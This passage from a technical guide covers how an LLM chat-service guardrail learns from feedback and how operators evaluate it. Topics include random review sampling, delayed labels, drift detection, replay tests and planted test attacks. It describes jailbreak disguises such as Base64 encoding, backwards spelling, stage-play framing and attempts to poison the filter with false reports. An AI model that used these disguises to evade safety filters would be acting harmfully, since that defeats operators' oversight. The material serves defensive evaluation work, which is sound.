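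For each of the 240, reviewers should check whether the report was correct and whether the served version now blocks the attack. Rejecting a correct report does no harm if it duplicates one that the guardrail has already learned from. If the report was correct and the attack still gets through, the rejection did harm, and the recorded reason shows which condition to change. When many such cases share one reason, the operator can relax the corresponding condition on a test copy, rerun the month's rejected signals, and count how many correct and incorrect reports the copy accepts.

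## Getting labels for requests whose outcome nobody sees

Even a filter that accepts every correct report can learn only from requests that somebody labels. When the chat service's guardrail blocks a request, the model never answers it, so nobody knows whether the answer would have been harmful. When the guardrail passes an attack, often the only person who sees the harmful answer is the attacker, who has no reason to report it.

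The filter's decisions therefore determine what evidence it gets, and that evidence can make it look much better than it is. In the running example, about 19 of the 500 daily misses lead to a report. An operator who knew about all 1,500 blocked attacks but only those 19 misses would calculate a recall of 1,500 / 1,519, or 99%, when the true recall is 1,500 / 2,000, or 75%.

### Apple tasting and selective labels

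*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) describes a learner that accepts or rejects items one at a time and finds out whether an item was good only if it accepts it, just as a person must taste an apple to judge it. Such feedback is also called one-sided. For a filter, accepting means letting a request pass.

Learning is still possible under these conditions, but it takes more mistakes. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, studied learners that make no random choices, in the case where some rule in a known class labels every item correctly. They proved that the number of mistakes is at most proportional to

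√(L × T × log T)

Here T is the number of items and L is the Littlestone dimension, which measures how complex the class of rules is. With full feedback, the best such learner makes at most L mistakes, however many items it sees. If L is 10, the formula gives about 960 mistakes in 10,000 items and 11,800 in a million (with natural logarithms and the constant factor set to 1). The error rate falls from 9.6% to 1.2%, so the learner improves, but it keeps making mistakes to get information.

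The chat service is worse off than the apple taster because it learns the labels of fewer than 4% of the attacks it lets through.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) addresses the related problem of evaluating a model when some outcomes are never observed. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge grants bail. The paper's method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, uses the model to choose the riskiest of them to detain until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares the results with that judge's. All the outcomes needed for the model's results are known because the lenient judge released everyone in the starting group.

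If some business customers block requests at a score of 0.7 and others at 0.5, requests scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 pass for the first group, and reviewers can label them. Those labels indicate what the second group is blocking only if the two groups get similar traffic. A guardrail with one threshold for everyone doesn't allow this comparison.

Standard statistical corrections for biased samples may not help either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that they often fail even when no hidden factors influence the decisions. They can fail, for example, when a guardrail blocks every request that scores above 0.5. The chance of observing the outcome of such a request is zero, and giving more weight to lower-scoring requests can't replace the missing evidence.

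### How a filter confirms its own mistakes

Suppose a filter estimates how often requests on each topic are harmful, and blocks a topic when its estimate is above 50%. On one topic, the true rate is 20%. There is about a 6% chance that at least three of the first five requests are harmful, which would push the estimate to 60% or more. The filter then blocks the topic, gets no further outcomes and never corrects the estimate. With 100 such topics, it would permanently block about six.

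The defense can also make the opposite mistake and pass a harmful topic that looked safe at first. It would correct this mistake if people reported the attacks, but in the chat service they mostly don't.

Retraining makes this worse if the service treats its own blocks as proof of harm. Each day, the training data would gain 11,500 examples labelled harmful, 10,000 of them wrongly. Treating a missing report as "benign" causes the opposite error, because it can label harmful requests as harmless.

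*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, by Manapat, describes a version of this problem at the payment company Stripe. Stripe's fraud model blocked payments with a score above 50. When engineers trained a new model a year later with the same method and the same amount of data, it did much worse in validation. Manapat thinks the main cause was that the new data left out the payments the old model had blocked. People often attribute such a drop to fraudsters adapting, which Manapat thinks does happen but was not the main cause here.

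### Reviewing blocked requests at random

The remedy is to choose requests for review at random, with a known probability, and weight each one by the inverse of that probability:

estimated number of attacks = Σ y_i / p_i

The sum runs over the reviewed requests. y_i is 1 if request i was an attack and 0 if not, and p_i is the chance that request i was chosen for review. An attack with a 2% chance of review adds 50 to the total 2% of the time and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The estimate is therefore right on average, however bad the filter's decisions are, as long as every request has some chance of review and the reviewers' labels are correct.

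If the chat service reviews 2% of its 11,500 daily blocks, reviewers get 230 cases, about 30 of them real attacks. Each case represents 50 blocks, so the estimate is 30 × 50 = 1,500 blocked attacks a day and a precision of 30 / 230, or 13%. At two minutes a case, the review takes one person about a working day.

One day's sample gives only a rough estimate, since by chance alone the measured precision would fall between about 9% and 17% on 19 days out of 20. Pooling 30 days of samples narrows the range to between 12% and 14%. The reviews also give the update rule about 200 correctly labelled false positives a day, including ones that no user would have reported.

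### Finding the attacks that got through

Uniform sampling works poorly for missed attacks because they are rare. A random 10,000 of the 988,500 passed requests would contain about five missed attacks. On most days the sample would contain between 1 and 10, so the estimate of daily misses could range from about 100 to 1,000. At two minutes each, the reviews would take more than 40 working days.

The operator can find more attacks by reviewing high-scoring requests more often. Suppose the guardrail gives every request a score from 0 to 1 and blocks at 0.5:

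| Score | Passed requests | Attacks among them | Chance of review | Reviewed | Attacks found | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 8,500 | 300 | 20% | 1,700 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 80,000 | 120 | 1% | 800 | 1.2 | 100 |
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 80 | 0.05% | 450 | 0.04 | 2,000 |

These 2,950 reviews find about 61 attacks a day, while the same number of reviews of uniformly sampled requests would find one or two. Sampling by score is clearly better for an operator who wants training examples.

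However, it does not improve the estimate of total misses. On 96% of days, reviewers find no attack in the bottom row, and the estimate averages about 420. On the other days, finding one there adds 2,000 to the estimate. The standard error is about 416, slightly higher than with uniform sampling. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) gives the general rule that the variance of such estimates grows roughly with the range of the weights. Reviewing 4%, 1% and 0.2% of the three groups takes about the same number of reviews and cuts the standard error to about 243, but finds only 13 attacks.

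The bottom row also contains the attacks that the guardrail is most confidently wrong about, such as misinformation in ordinary wording. Reviewers almost never find anything in that group, but if they stopped reviewing it, the estimate would leave out 80 attacks a day and nobody could tell from the results. It's better to keep a small random sample there and add a second sample selected using a signal other than the guardrail's score, such as another detector's score or an account's earlier attacks.

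### Where the labels come from

A random sample still needs somebody, or something, to say which requests were attacks:

| Source | Main cost | Main bias | Can the operator weight the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing some blocked requests | Harm from the attacks among them | Harm that nobody reports looks benign | Yes, if the release is random |
| Human review without release | Reviewers' time | Mistakes can outnumber rare attacks | Yes, if the sample is random |
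| A stronger model as judge | Computing | It may miss the same attacks as the guardrail | Yes, if the sample is random |
| Customer reports | Very little | They cover only what users notice and object to | No, because the chance of a report is unknown |

Payment companies can release requests they would normally block, because they eventually find out which payments were fraudulent. In an example with invented numbers, Manapat describes a service that would normally block 100,000 of a million payments but lets a random 5% of those through. Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so the model would have caught about 80,000 fraudulent payments. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored too low to block, which gives a recall of 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%. In training, each released payment gets a weight of 20.

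Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none of those with the highest scores. The company can then treat the losses as a fixed monthly budget.

Most chat services shouldn't release a sample of blocked requests when the content is dangerous. Releasing 2% would mean answering about 30 attacks a day, or 11,000 a year. Unlike a stolen payment, which a bank can refund, instructions for making a weapon can't be taken back. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta on financial fraud, notes that product or regulatory limits often rule out release in that field too.

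The release might not even produce labels. Cardholders report fraud by disputing strange charges, but an attacker who gets a harmful answer won't report it. Release makes more sense for minor matters such as mild profanity, where the user can judge the result and mistakes do little harm.

Having people review requests without releasing them works better for a guardrail than for a fraud model, because the harm is often visible in the request itself. But if reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless requests harmful, they will flag about 100 harmless requests in a random sample of 10,000 passed requests, along with the five real attacks. The weighted estimate would then be over 10,000 missed attacks a day instead of 500. A second reviewer should therefore check every "harmful" verdict in this sample.

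Annotators also often disagree. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who run machine-learning systems. One engineer at a bank said the in-house annotators' labels often conflicted and the organization didn't know how to resolve this. Another had spent two to three years building a process for people to label live data.

A stronger model can reduce the number of requests people have to read. Suppose it judges 100,000 random passed requests a day, which contain about 51 attacks, and flags 80% of the attacks and 0.5% of the harmless requests. People then have to read about 540 requests to confirm some 40 attacks. At one cent per judgement, the model costs $1,000 a day. The ten or so attacks it misses are among the more than 99,000 requests it cleared, so people should also read a random sample of those. Hiding the guardrail's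 verdict from the stronger model, as Uber does, helps, but two models trained on similar data can still make the same mistake.

Customer reports are worth collecting because they can reveal kinds of harm that no detector looks for, as when Sangfor's customers pointed out new categories. But they can't replace a random sample, because if reports of one kind of attack double, the operator can't tell whether attacks doubled or users became twice as likely to complain.

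Tocker proposes a way to estimate the fraud rate among blocked transactions when it isn't possible to release some of them or review enough of them. A model trained on passed transactions predicts fraud risk, and each blocked transaction is matched with the ten passed ones whose predicted risk is closest. The fraud rate among the matches is the estimate for the blocked group. On a public set of credit card transactions, with 100 blocked in each trial, the estimates were off by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with almost 10 when transactions were matched on their estimated chance of being blocked.

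These figures are approximate. For several methods, Tocker's results list a root-mean-square error below the mean absolute error, which is impossible. In simulations where the prediction model had the wrong form, the 95% confidence intervals for most methods contained the true value only about 75% of the time. The method also needs reliable labels for passed requests, which a guardrail mostly lacks.

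### Labels that arrive weeks late

Even when a label arrives, it may be too late to be useful. An engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that "feedback is always delayed by at least 2 weeks" and sometimes never arrives. The engineer called this the number one problem. Some pipelines that retrain daily can fail because no new labels have come in. Stripe leaves the latest 60 days of payments out of both training and validation so that disputes have time to arrive. Engineers who had worked on recommender systems didn't have this problem, because users click or dismiss a suggestion almost at once.

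Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much delay can add to regret, the filter's loss beyond that of the best fixed filter. Their method runs several copies of the update rule. A copy that is waiting for its label makes no more decisions, and another copy takes the next round. If at most m labels are outstanding at any time, the method needs m + 1 copies, and each handles about n / (m + 1) of the n rounds. When f(n) is the limit on regret without delay, the limit with delay is

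(m + 1) × f(n / (m + 1))

If f(n) is proportional to √n, as for online gradient descent, delay multiplies the limit by √(m + 1).

For the chat service, assume one update a day and count each day's labels as one round. This gives a weaker guarantee than counting every request separately, but it fits a filter that changes only once a day. With D = 10 and G = 1 as before, the limit on average regret without delay is 10 / √n:

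| Delay | Copies needed | Regret limit multiplied by | Days until average regret is at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 400 |
| 1 day | 2 | 1.4 | 800 |
| 14 days | 15 | 3.9 | 6,000 |
| 60 days | 61 | 7.8 | 24,400 |

A two-week delay increases the time from about 13 months to 16 years. These are worst-case limits, and a real filter may do far better. The theorem also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the learner's decision, but a user may complain about a wrongful block within minutes, while a missed attack may go unnoticed for weeks.

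Delay multiplies regret when an adversary can choose the sequence of requests. If requests come from a fixed random source, Joulani and colleagues show that delay adds only a limited amount to total regret, and its effect on average regret fades over time. Delay is therefore most harmful when attackers change their methods. If they switch every ten days and labels take 14, every label describes an attack they have already stopped using.

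*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites an optimal regret limit of order √(TK) + √D for a learner that chooses among K options in each of T rounds and sees only the result of its choice. D is the sum of all the delays. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) similarly splits regret into a part caused by delay and a part independent of it. With one round per day and a constant 14-day delay, D grows by 14 each round, so √D still grows with the square root of time.

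Random review has the advantage that the operator decides when it happens. Reviewers can label each day's sample the same day, whereas the operator can't control when reports and disputes arrive.

### What an operator can check without labels

Some methods need no labels to check for signs that a model is getting worse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces one, D3M, which measures how much plausible versions of the same model disagree. These versions should mostly agree when the training data makes a request's classification clear, but they are more likely to disagree on unfamiliar requests.

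In training, D3M learns a range of possible weights for the model's last layer instead of a single set. It draws many batches from held-back familiar data. For each batch, it samples several versions of the model, compares their predictions with the main model's, and records the highest disagreement rate. In live use, it does the same with a batch of new requests and raises an alarm if the highest rate is unusually high compared with the earlier batches. For example, if 90% of familiar batches stayed below 14%, a batch of 50 requests with at most ten disagreements for any sampled version (20%) would set off the alarm.

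The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where they knew that the model's performance had dropped, with the false alarm rate set at 10%. It detected the drop this often:

| Data | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

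The heart disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 samples. An older method, Detectron, did better on the first two datasets at that size, but it needs the original training data and must retrain models during monitoring. On hospital records, D3M raised few false alarms when the patient population changed over the years without hurting the model's predictions. It raised the alarm when a model trained on adults up to 52 was used on older patients, for whom the model was less accurate.

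D3M's guarantees hold only if what counts as harmful stays the same and the traffic doesn't change too much. Attackers can break these assumptions. If the chat service bans a kind of request that it used to allow, the requests look the same as before and the versions still agree, although their verdicts on it are now wrong. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitoring research, also describes this kind of change as hard to detect. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in some cases where the model has got worse, D3M detects it about as rarely as it raises false alarms. An attack that every version confidently classes as safe would probably be such a case.

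A check on all traffic can also miss disagreements about rare attacks. The 250 daily Base64 attacks are 0.025% of the chat service's traffic, so even if the versions disagreed about every one, the overall disagreement rate would hardly change. Among the 5,250 daily requests that contain Base64, the same disagreements would raise the rate by almost 5 percentage points. An operator should therefore run the check separately on small groups of requests, with batches much larger than 50. Each extra group adds false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 10%, a daily check on one group produces about 36 a year.

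A filter that updates daily also needs a new reference for each version. If the operator calibrates the reference on last week's traffic, D3M will treat a new attack that began that week as normal. Using a fixed set of older requests avoids this, but the set becomes less representative as ordinary traffic changes.

An alarm can show where labels are most needed, but not whether the guardrail is wrong or merely uncertain, or whether an update has helped. If disagreement rises among Base64 requests, the service can raise their chance of review from 1% to 10% that day, record the new probability, and have about 500 of them labelled by evening.

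## Replaying recorded traffic through the update path

An operator who has recorded requests and the feedback on them can test the update path without waiting for new attacks. A replay runs these records through the real update code in the order they arrived, on a copy of the system that makes no live decisions. The operator can also replay the same month several times, changing one thing each time, which is impossible in production.

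### Testing each day before learning from it

A 30-day replay for the chat service starts with the version that was in service on the first day. For each day, the replay software takes these steps:

1. The current version decides on the day's requests, and the software records its decisions.
2. The software releases every feedback signal that arrived that day, including signals about earlier requests.
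3. The production code labels the signals, joins them to their requests, applies the gates and runs any update.
4. The resulting version decides on the next day's requests.

Researchers call this prequential evaluation, or "test, then train". *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) describes it as the most common way to evaluate models that learn from a stream. Prequential evaluation gives lower scores than a separate test set, partly because it counts the mistakes a model makes before it has learned much. The operator should therefore plot the results by day instead of relying on one average.

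A filter has to be tested on each batch of recorded attacks before it learns from them, because it can memorize. Suppose a filter stores the exact text of every reported attack. If engineers update it with Monday's attacks and then test it on them, it blocks them all, but it might block none of Tuesday's. Exact copies are common in security data. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) found that between 11% and 36% of the records in three intrusion-detection datasets duplicated another record. A filter that memorizes can block later copies of attacks it has stored, so it's useful to score repeated attacks separately from new ones.

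The replay also has to release each signal on the day it arrived. If an analyst took ten days to reach a verdict, releasing it on the day of the request would make the filter seem to learn ten days sooner than it can.

### What shuffled data hides

Many published tests of security filters ignore the order of events. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers split the data at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Suppose the chat service has 60 days of records, and Base64 attacks begin on day 31 at 250 a day. The guardrail would then train on about 6,750 of the 7,500 Base64 attacks before its first test. The score wouldn't measure how the guardrail would have done on day 31, when it had seen no Base64 attacks, or how long it would have taken to learn to detect them.

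*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on two well-known Android malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. With cross-validation, Drebin's F1 was 91 and MaMaDroid's was 83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, F1 fell to 58 and 32. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and the random splits in cross-validation put a member of almost every family in the training data.

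Their framework, also called TESSERACT, enforces three rules:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- The harmful and harmless examples in each test period must come from the same dates.
- The share of harmful examples in the test must match the share in real use.

The rule about dates is easy to break when testing a guardrail. If the attacks come from a jailbreak collection published in 2024 and the harmless requests come from last week's traffic, the guardrail may learn to distinguish old wording from new.

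To summarize performance over time, the researchers use the area under time (AUT), which averages the scores of neighbouring periods:

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (f_k + f_(k+1)) / 2

Here f_k is the score in period k, and the sum runs over the N − 1 pairs of neighbouring periods. If F1 is 90, 50 and 40 in three successive months, the AUT is (70 + 45) / 2 = 57.5. Evaluators should also report the three monthly scores, because a steady 57.5 would give the same AUT.

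The researchers also retrained both detectors every month on newly labelled apps, choosing the apps that each detector was least certain about:

| Apps labelled over two years | Drebin, AUT of F1 | MaMaDroid, AUT of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| 709 (1%) | 70.8 | 45.6 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 79.6 | 65.6 |
| All 71,988 | 81.8 | 67.9 |

About 30 labels a month improved Drebin more than half as much as labelling everything did. We can tell only because the researchers also ran the detectors without updates. Without that baseline, an AUT of 70.8 could have come from a detector that was good to begin with and had learned nothing.

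Network traffic can change much faster than apps do. In *SOUL*, Amalapuram, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on two days of traffic and tested it on three new days. Its score for detecting attacks (maximum 1) fell from 0.985 to 0.506.

### Feedback on, feedback off, and permuted labels

Three replays of the same month can show whether a filter learns from the content of the feedback. The first runs as in production, with feedback on. Another runs with feedback off. The update job still starts every day but receives no new signals, so any change comes from retraining on old data.

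The remaining run uses permuted labels, which the software shuffles among each day's labelled requests, separately for each source. The update code gets the same requests and the same number of harmful labels at the same times, but the labels no longer relate to the content.

Suppose the chat service replays 30 days with three different filters. As in the earlier example, a version that is 30 days old has a recall of 60%, and an up-to-date one has 75%. The results for the last day, with recall followed by the number of false positives, might be:

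| Filter | Feedback on | Feedback off | Permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from content | 75%, 10,000 | 60%, 10,000 | 55%, 14,000 |
| Stalled | 60%, 10,000 | 60%, 10,000 | 60%, 10,000 |
| Reacts only to volume | 70%, 25,000 | 60%, 10,000 | 70%, 25,000 |

The filter in the bottom row lowers its blocking threshold whenever many harmful labels arrive. Its recall rises 10 points with feedback on, but it rises exactly as much when the labels are permuted, so the filter hasn't learned what the attacks look like. An operator who compared only recall with feedback on and off would wrongly conclude that it was learning. Tightening a filter during a wave of attacks may still be a reasonable emergency measure.

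One shuffle could give an unusual result by chance, so it's better to repeat the permuted run with different shuffles. With 19 permuted runs, the real run would have only a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all if the labels' content made no difference.

Permuting the labels has no effect when they are all the same. For example, the jailbreak store in GuardrailAgent receives only harmful examples. In such cases, the software can instead attach the "harmful" labels to randomly chosen requests from the same day.

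A release gate can also hide the effect of permuted labels. If it rejects every update trained on them, the permuted run will match the run with feedback off. This suggests the gate is working, but the operator has to repeat the permuted run without the gate to test the update rule itself. The ungated run is also useful after a month with nothing new to learn. A working filter may then score the same with feedback on and off, but training on wrong labels should still make it worse.

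### Early tests of updating intrusion detectors

Andresini, Pendlebury and colleagues extended TESSERACT to network intrusion detection in *INSOMNIA* (2021). Their detector updates continuously. It shortens the delay before each update by selecting which traffic to learn from, and reduces analysts' work by estimating some labels itself. They concluded that a detector has to account for drift to be effective.

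A detector that trains on its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes, so the operator has to score the replay against labels from another source. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite a study in which a self-updating malware detector got worse because it kept training on its own unverified labels.

In *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) criticized the INSOMNIA test for using one week of simulated traffic from a few devices. Their system, OWAD, updates anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag everything else. When normal activity changes, such a detector can produce thousands of false alarms.

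OWAD converts the detector's scores into better-calibrated probabilities, then uses a statistical test to compare recent scores with older ones. If they differ, it selects a small set of new records that best accounts for the change, and analysts label them. It then updates the detector on the records the analysts labelled normal, penalizing changes to weights that matter for older behaviour that is still normal.

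The researchers tested OWAD on ten years of traffic from decoy machines at Kyoto University, 214 days of supercomputer logs, and 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. On the supercomputer logs, they updated each detector once, in the first period after training, with labels for at most 30% of the records set aside for updating:

| Detector | F1, period 1 | F1, period 3 | False positives, period 3 |
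|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 74 | 42 | 6,585 |
| Retrained on old and new records | 74 | 43 | 6,213 |
| Updated by OWAD | 82 | 65 | 2,519 |

The period 3 results are more convincing than those from period 1. Han and colleagues split each period's records at random, half for updating and half for testing, so the period 1 test covered days OWAD had already learned from, while period 3 came later. Ordinary retraining used just as many labels and changed the model, but hardly improved it.

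The researchers also tried OWAD on a Chinese power company's control system over 18 weeks in 2021 and 2022. They updated the detectors for two devices in week 9 and tested them in week 18. The updated detectors raised 154 and 98 false alarms, compared with the 1,678 and 3,103 they would have raised without the update. On one of the devices, a system update had changed the order in which services started.

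The order of events in this trial was right, but the researchers counted only false alarms because they didn't know which real attacks had occurred. A detector that had stopped flagging anything would have scored even better, with no false alarms.

### Results from 2026 on updates and label budgets

These systems are now mainly of historical interest, and newer studies look more closely at when an update helps. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues compared a detector that never changes with one that adopts every retrained version. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of attacks detected and the share of benign traffic allowed through.

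In one experiment, the researchers proposed updates at random times although the traffic hadn't changed. The original detector had trained on 2,000 examples each of benign traffic and attacks, and the new versions on only 512 of each. Adopting them lowered balanced accuracy by 1.70, 0.65 and 0.24 points on the three datasets. When the new versions also had 2,000 of each, balanced accuracy changed by between −0.02 and +0.19 points. The losses therefore came from training on too little data, which is a risk for a filter that retrains from scratch on a few days' feedback.

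When the traffic changed gradually, even the versions with 512 examples beat the unchanged detector, by 8.90, 2.13 and 1.44 points. The researchers created this change by mixing older and newer traffic. They also ran 13 replays of real traffic in time order, and adopting every update did at least as well as never updating in all of them.

Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, studied which traffic to label. Their classifier identifies 21 types of smart-home device from network traffic rather than detecting attacks, but it has the same problem. They trained it on traffic from late 2021 and tracked its performance for two years. Its F1 score started at 97 and began to fall in mid-2022.

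In the second half of 2023, the classifier partly recovered without any update because some devices went back to behaving more as they had before. If someone had been updating it at the time, they would probably have credited the updates for the recovery. A comparison run with feedback turned off prevents this mistake.

The researchers found that labelling a uniform random sample worked better than labelling the examples picked by a drift detector, which covered only some of the new behaviour. The detector was more useful for deciding how many examples to label. This seems to conflict with OWAD's results, where carefully selected examples did best, but the two studies used different detectors and data. An operator can find out which method works better for a particular filter by replaying the same month of traffic twice, labelling the same number of examples each time but choosing them at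 random in one replay and with the detector in the other.

*SEED* (2026) evaluates malware detectors with just 50 to 250 labels a month. The chat service has far more, at 1,260 a month, but only about 24 of them concern Base64 attacks.

### Why a drift alarm doesn't prove adaptation

A drift detector raises an alarm when recent data differ from earlier data. Some detectors compare the traffic itself and need no labels. Others, including ADWIN and Page-Hinkley, can track the filter's error rate, which requires labels.

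ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", keeps a window of recent results. It tries many ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the average error in the two parts differs by more than a limit, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. In the version with the strictest guarantee, the limit is

√(ln(4n / δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

Here n is the number of results in the window, n_old and n_new are the numbers in each part, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With δ = 0.002, the error rate has to change by 19 percentage points to trigger an alarm when each part has 400 results, and by 6 points when each has 4,000. Common software uses a more sensitive formula, but a filter with few labels will still detect small changes late.

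Page-Hinkley instead adds up how far the errors exceed their average so far:

m_t = Σ (x_i − average of x_1 to x_i − δ)

The sum runs from i = 1 to t, and δ is now a small allowance for normal variation. The alarm goes off when m_t exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold λ. Suppose the chat service measures the percentage of attacks it misses each day, with δ = 1 and λ = 12:

| Day | Missed attacks (%) | Average so far | Added to the sum | Sum | Above its lowest value |
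|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | −1 | −5 | 0 |
| 6 | 31 | 26 | +4 | −1 | 4 |
| 7 | 33 | 27 | +5 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 35 | 28 | +6 | 10 | 15 (alarm) |

The alarm on day 8 is useful because it can trigger an update or alert an engineer. But people often treat it as evidence that the filter has adapted, especially if the alarm starts an update automatically and then stops.

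A lack of further alarms after an update doesn't show that the update worked. Engineers normally restart Page-Hinkley after an alarm, and it then calculates a new average. If the update fails and the guardrail keeps missing 35% of attacks, the new average is 35%, the sum falls by 1 each day, and no alarm goes off. If the update works and the miss rate returns to 25%, no alarm goes off either. ADWIN has the same weakness, because it drops the older, better results and keeps only the bad ones. It can also raise an alarm when errors fall, so a successful update may cause a second alarm while a failed one causes none.

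The operator has to compare errors after the update with errors before it, and with those of a version that didn't get the update. In the power-grid trial, OWAD's statistical test detected drift on the two devices in week 9, but the evidence that the update worked came from the false alarms in week 18. Better drift detectors may not help much in deciding whether to adopt a new version. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tried several that compare traffic distributions, and none improved that decision.

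### Where a replay can mislead

The recorded labels depend on what the old filter blocked and passed, so where possible the operator should score each run on requests selected at random for review. The recorded feedback may also include false reports from attackers trying to poison the filter gradually.

Attackers in a recording don't react to the updated filter. Suppose an update blocks 150 more Base64 attacks a day, and the recording contains 20 more days of them. The replay would count 3,000 more attacks stopped. In production, the attackers might have switched to another encoding after two days, and the update would have stopped only 300. Replaying conversations can cause a similar error. If an attacker's first message got through and nine more followed, the replay may count all ten as blocked, although the attacker might never have sent the other nine in that form if the first had been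 blocked.

The test copy can also behave differently from the production path. Software that reads the computer's clock may discard last month's labels as too old. If a month of traffic replays in an hour, a daily limit on reports per user may count the month's reports as one day's. The copy therefore needs a simulated clock and the same settings as production.

Small differences in how engineers build the copy can reverse the result. In one experiment by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, each new version of the detector scaled its input data with settings calculated for the original. Adopting the updates then lowered balanced accuracy by 4.95 points on one dataset. When each version calculated its own settings, the same updates raised it by 1.03 points.

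The operator can easily check the replay by running it on a day whose counts are already known. On the day counted earlier, the chat service received 400 signals and used 42 in an update. If the replay uses 300 of them, engineers have probably loaded labels from a database where the join and the gate no longer apply, and the test will miss the faults that matter most.

The operator can also compare the replay's decisions with the production log. If the guardrail learns to block Base64 within ten days in the replay but never did in production, the update rule can learn from this feedback. The engineers should then look for the fault in the steps the copy skipped or performed differently, such as the release to the live servers.

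## Planting known attacks and measuring the response

A replay usually leaves out part of the production path, such as the release to the live servers. To test the whole path, an operator can plant attacks in production, using harmless test requests with known labels. The operator sends some of these requests through the live filter, reports them as any user would, and later checks whether the filter blocks similar requests that nobody has reported.

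### Why standard test strings aren't enough

Security software already has standard test inputs. The EICAR test file is a harmless string of 68 characters that antivirus makers have agreed to detect as if it were a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to see if the smoke detector works. According to AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018), the file is meant to check that security software is installed and active. Spam filters have a similar string called GTUBE, and in *The GTUBE*, the Apache SpamAssassin project asks developers to write a rule that recognizes it.

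A filter that has learned nothing will still catch both strings, because its developers wrote the rules for them by hand. To test learning, the operator has to start with requests that the filter mostly lets through, then check whether feedback leads it to catch more of them.

### Building families of test requests

Suppose the chat service's operator creates 40 families of test requests. The requests in one family ask how to make an invented poison, with every word spelled backwards. Those in another ask how to open an invented brand of safe, in the form of a stage play. Within a family, the wording varies but the subject and the disguise stay the same.

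The requests are harmless because the poison and the safe don't exist. They still have to look harmful enough that a reviewer following the service's policy would label them harmful. Otherwise, the labelling step will correctly reject the reports.

For each family of attacks, the operator writes ten requests to report and a larger set of variants to hold back for testing. If the guardrail then blocks the ten reported requests but not the variants, it has only memorized the ten. The operator also writes harmless requests in the same disguise, such as a soup recipe spelled backwards, to check whether the guardrail has started blocking everything that uses it.

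The self-improving defense that Slater tested shows why all three are needed. After a breach, it can write two kinds of rule. One blocks prompts very close in meaning to a stored attack, and the other blocks text that matches a pattern, such as a word for teaching followed closely by "children" and "gun". In separate runs on 520 attacks, the close-match rules blocked 36 before the model could answer, while the pattern rules blocked 279. But the pattern rules also blocked 5% of harmless requests, while the close-match rules blocked none.

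### Giving feedback to half the families

The operator then runs the experiment:

1. Send 20 unseen variants from each family. The guardrail blocks 20% of them in every family.
2. Let software choose 20 of the 40 families at random.
3. Send the ten reportable requests from all 40 families, but report only those from the chosen 20.
4. A week later, send 20 new variants from every family.

The guardrail now blocks 75% of the variants in the families with feedback, up 55 points, and 25% in the others, up 5 points. Subtracting the 5-point rise that happened without feedback gives an effect of 50 points for the feedback.

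The comparison also protects against a more serious mistake. If an update had made the guardrail more likely to flag any unusual text, both groups might have risen to 75%. An operator who had reported every family would then have thought that the guardrail had learned 40 new attacks. With the unreported families for comparison, the measured effect of reporting would be zero.

Random selection prevents an engineer from choosing the families that might look easiest to learn, but it doesn't prevent spillover. If feedback on one backwards-spelling family helps the guardrail recognize another, the unreported families improve too, and the measured effect is too small. It's best to make the families as different as possible.

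### Why the family is the unit of analysis

The results of the 800 test requests in the second round aren't independent. If the guardrail learns to recognize one backwards request for the invented poison, it will probably recognize most of the others in that family.

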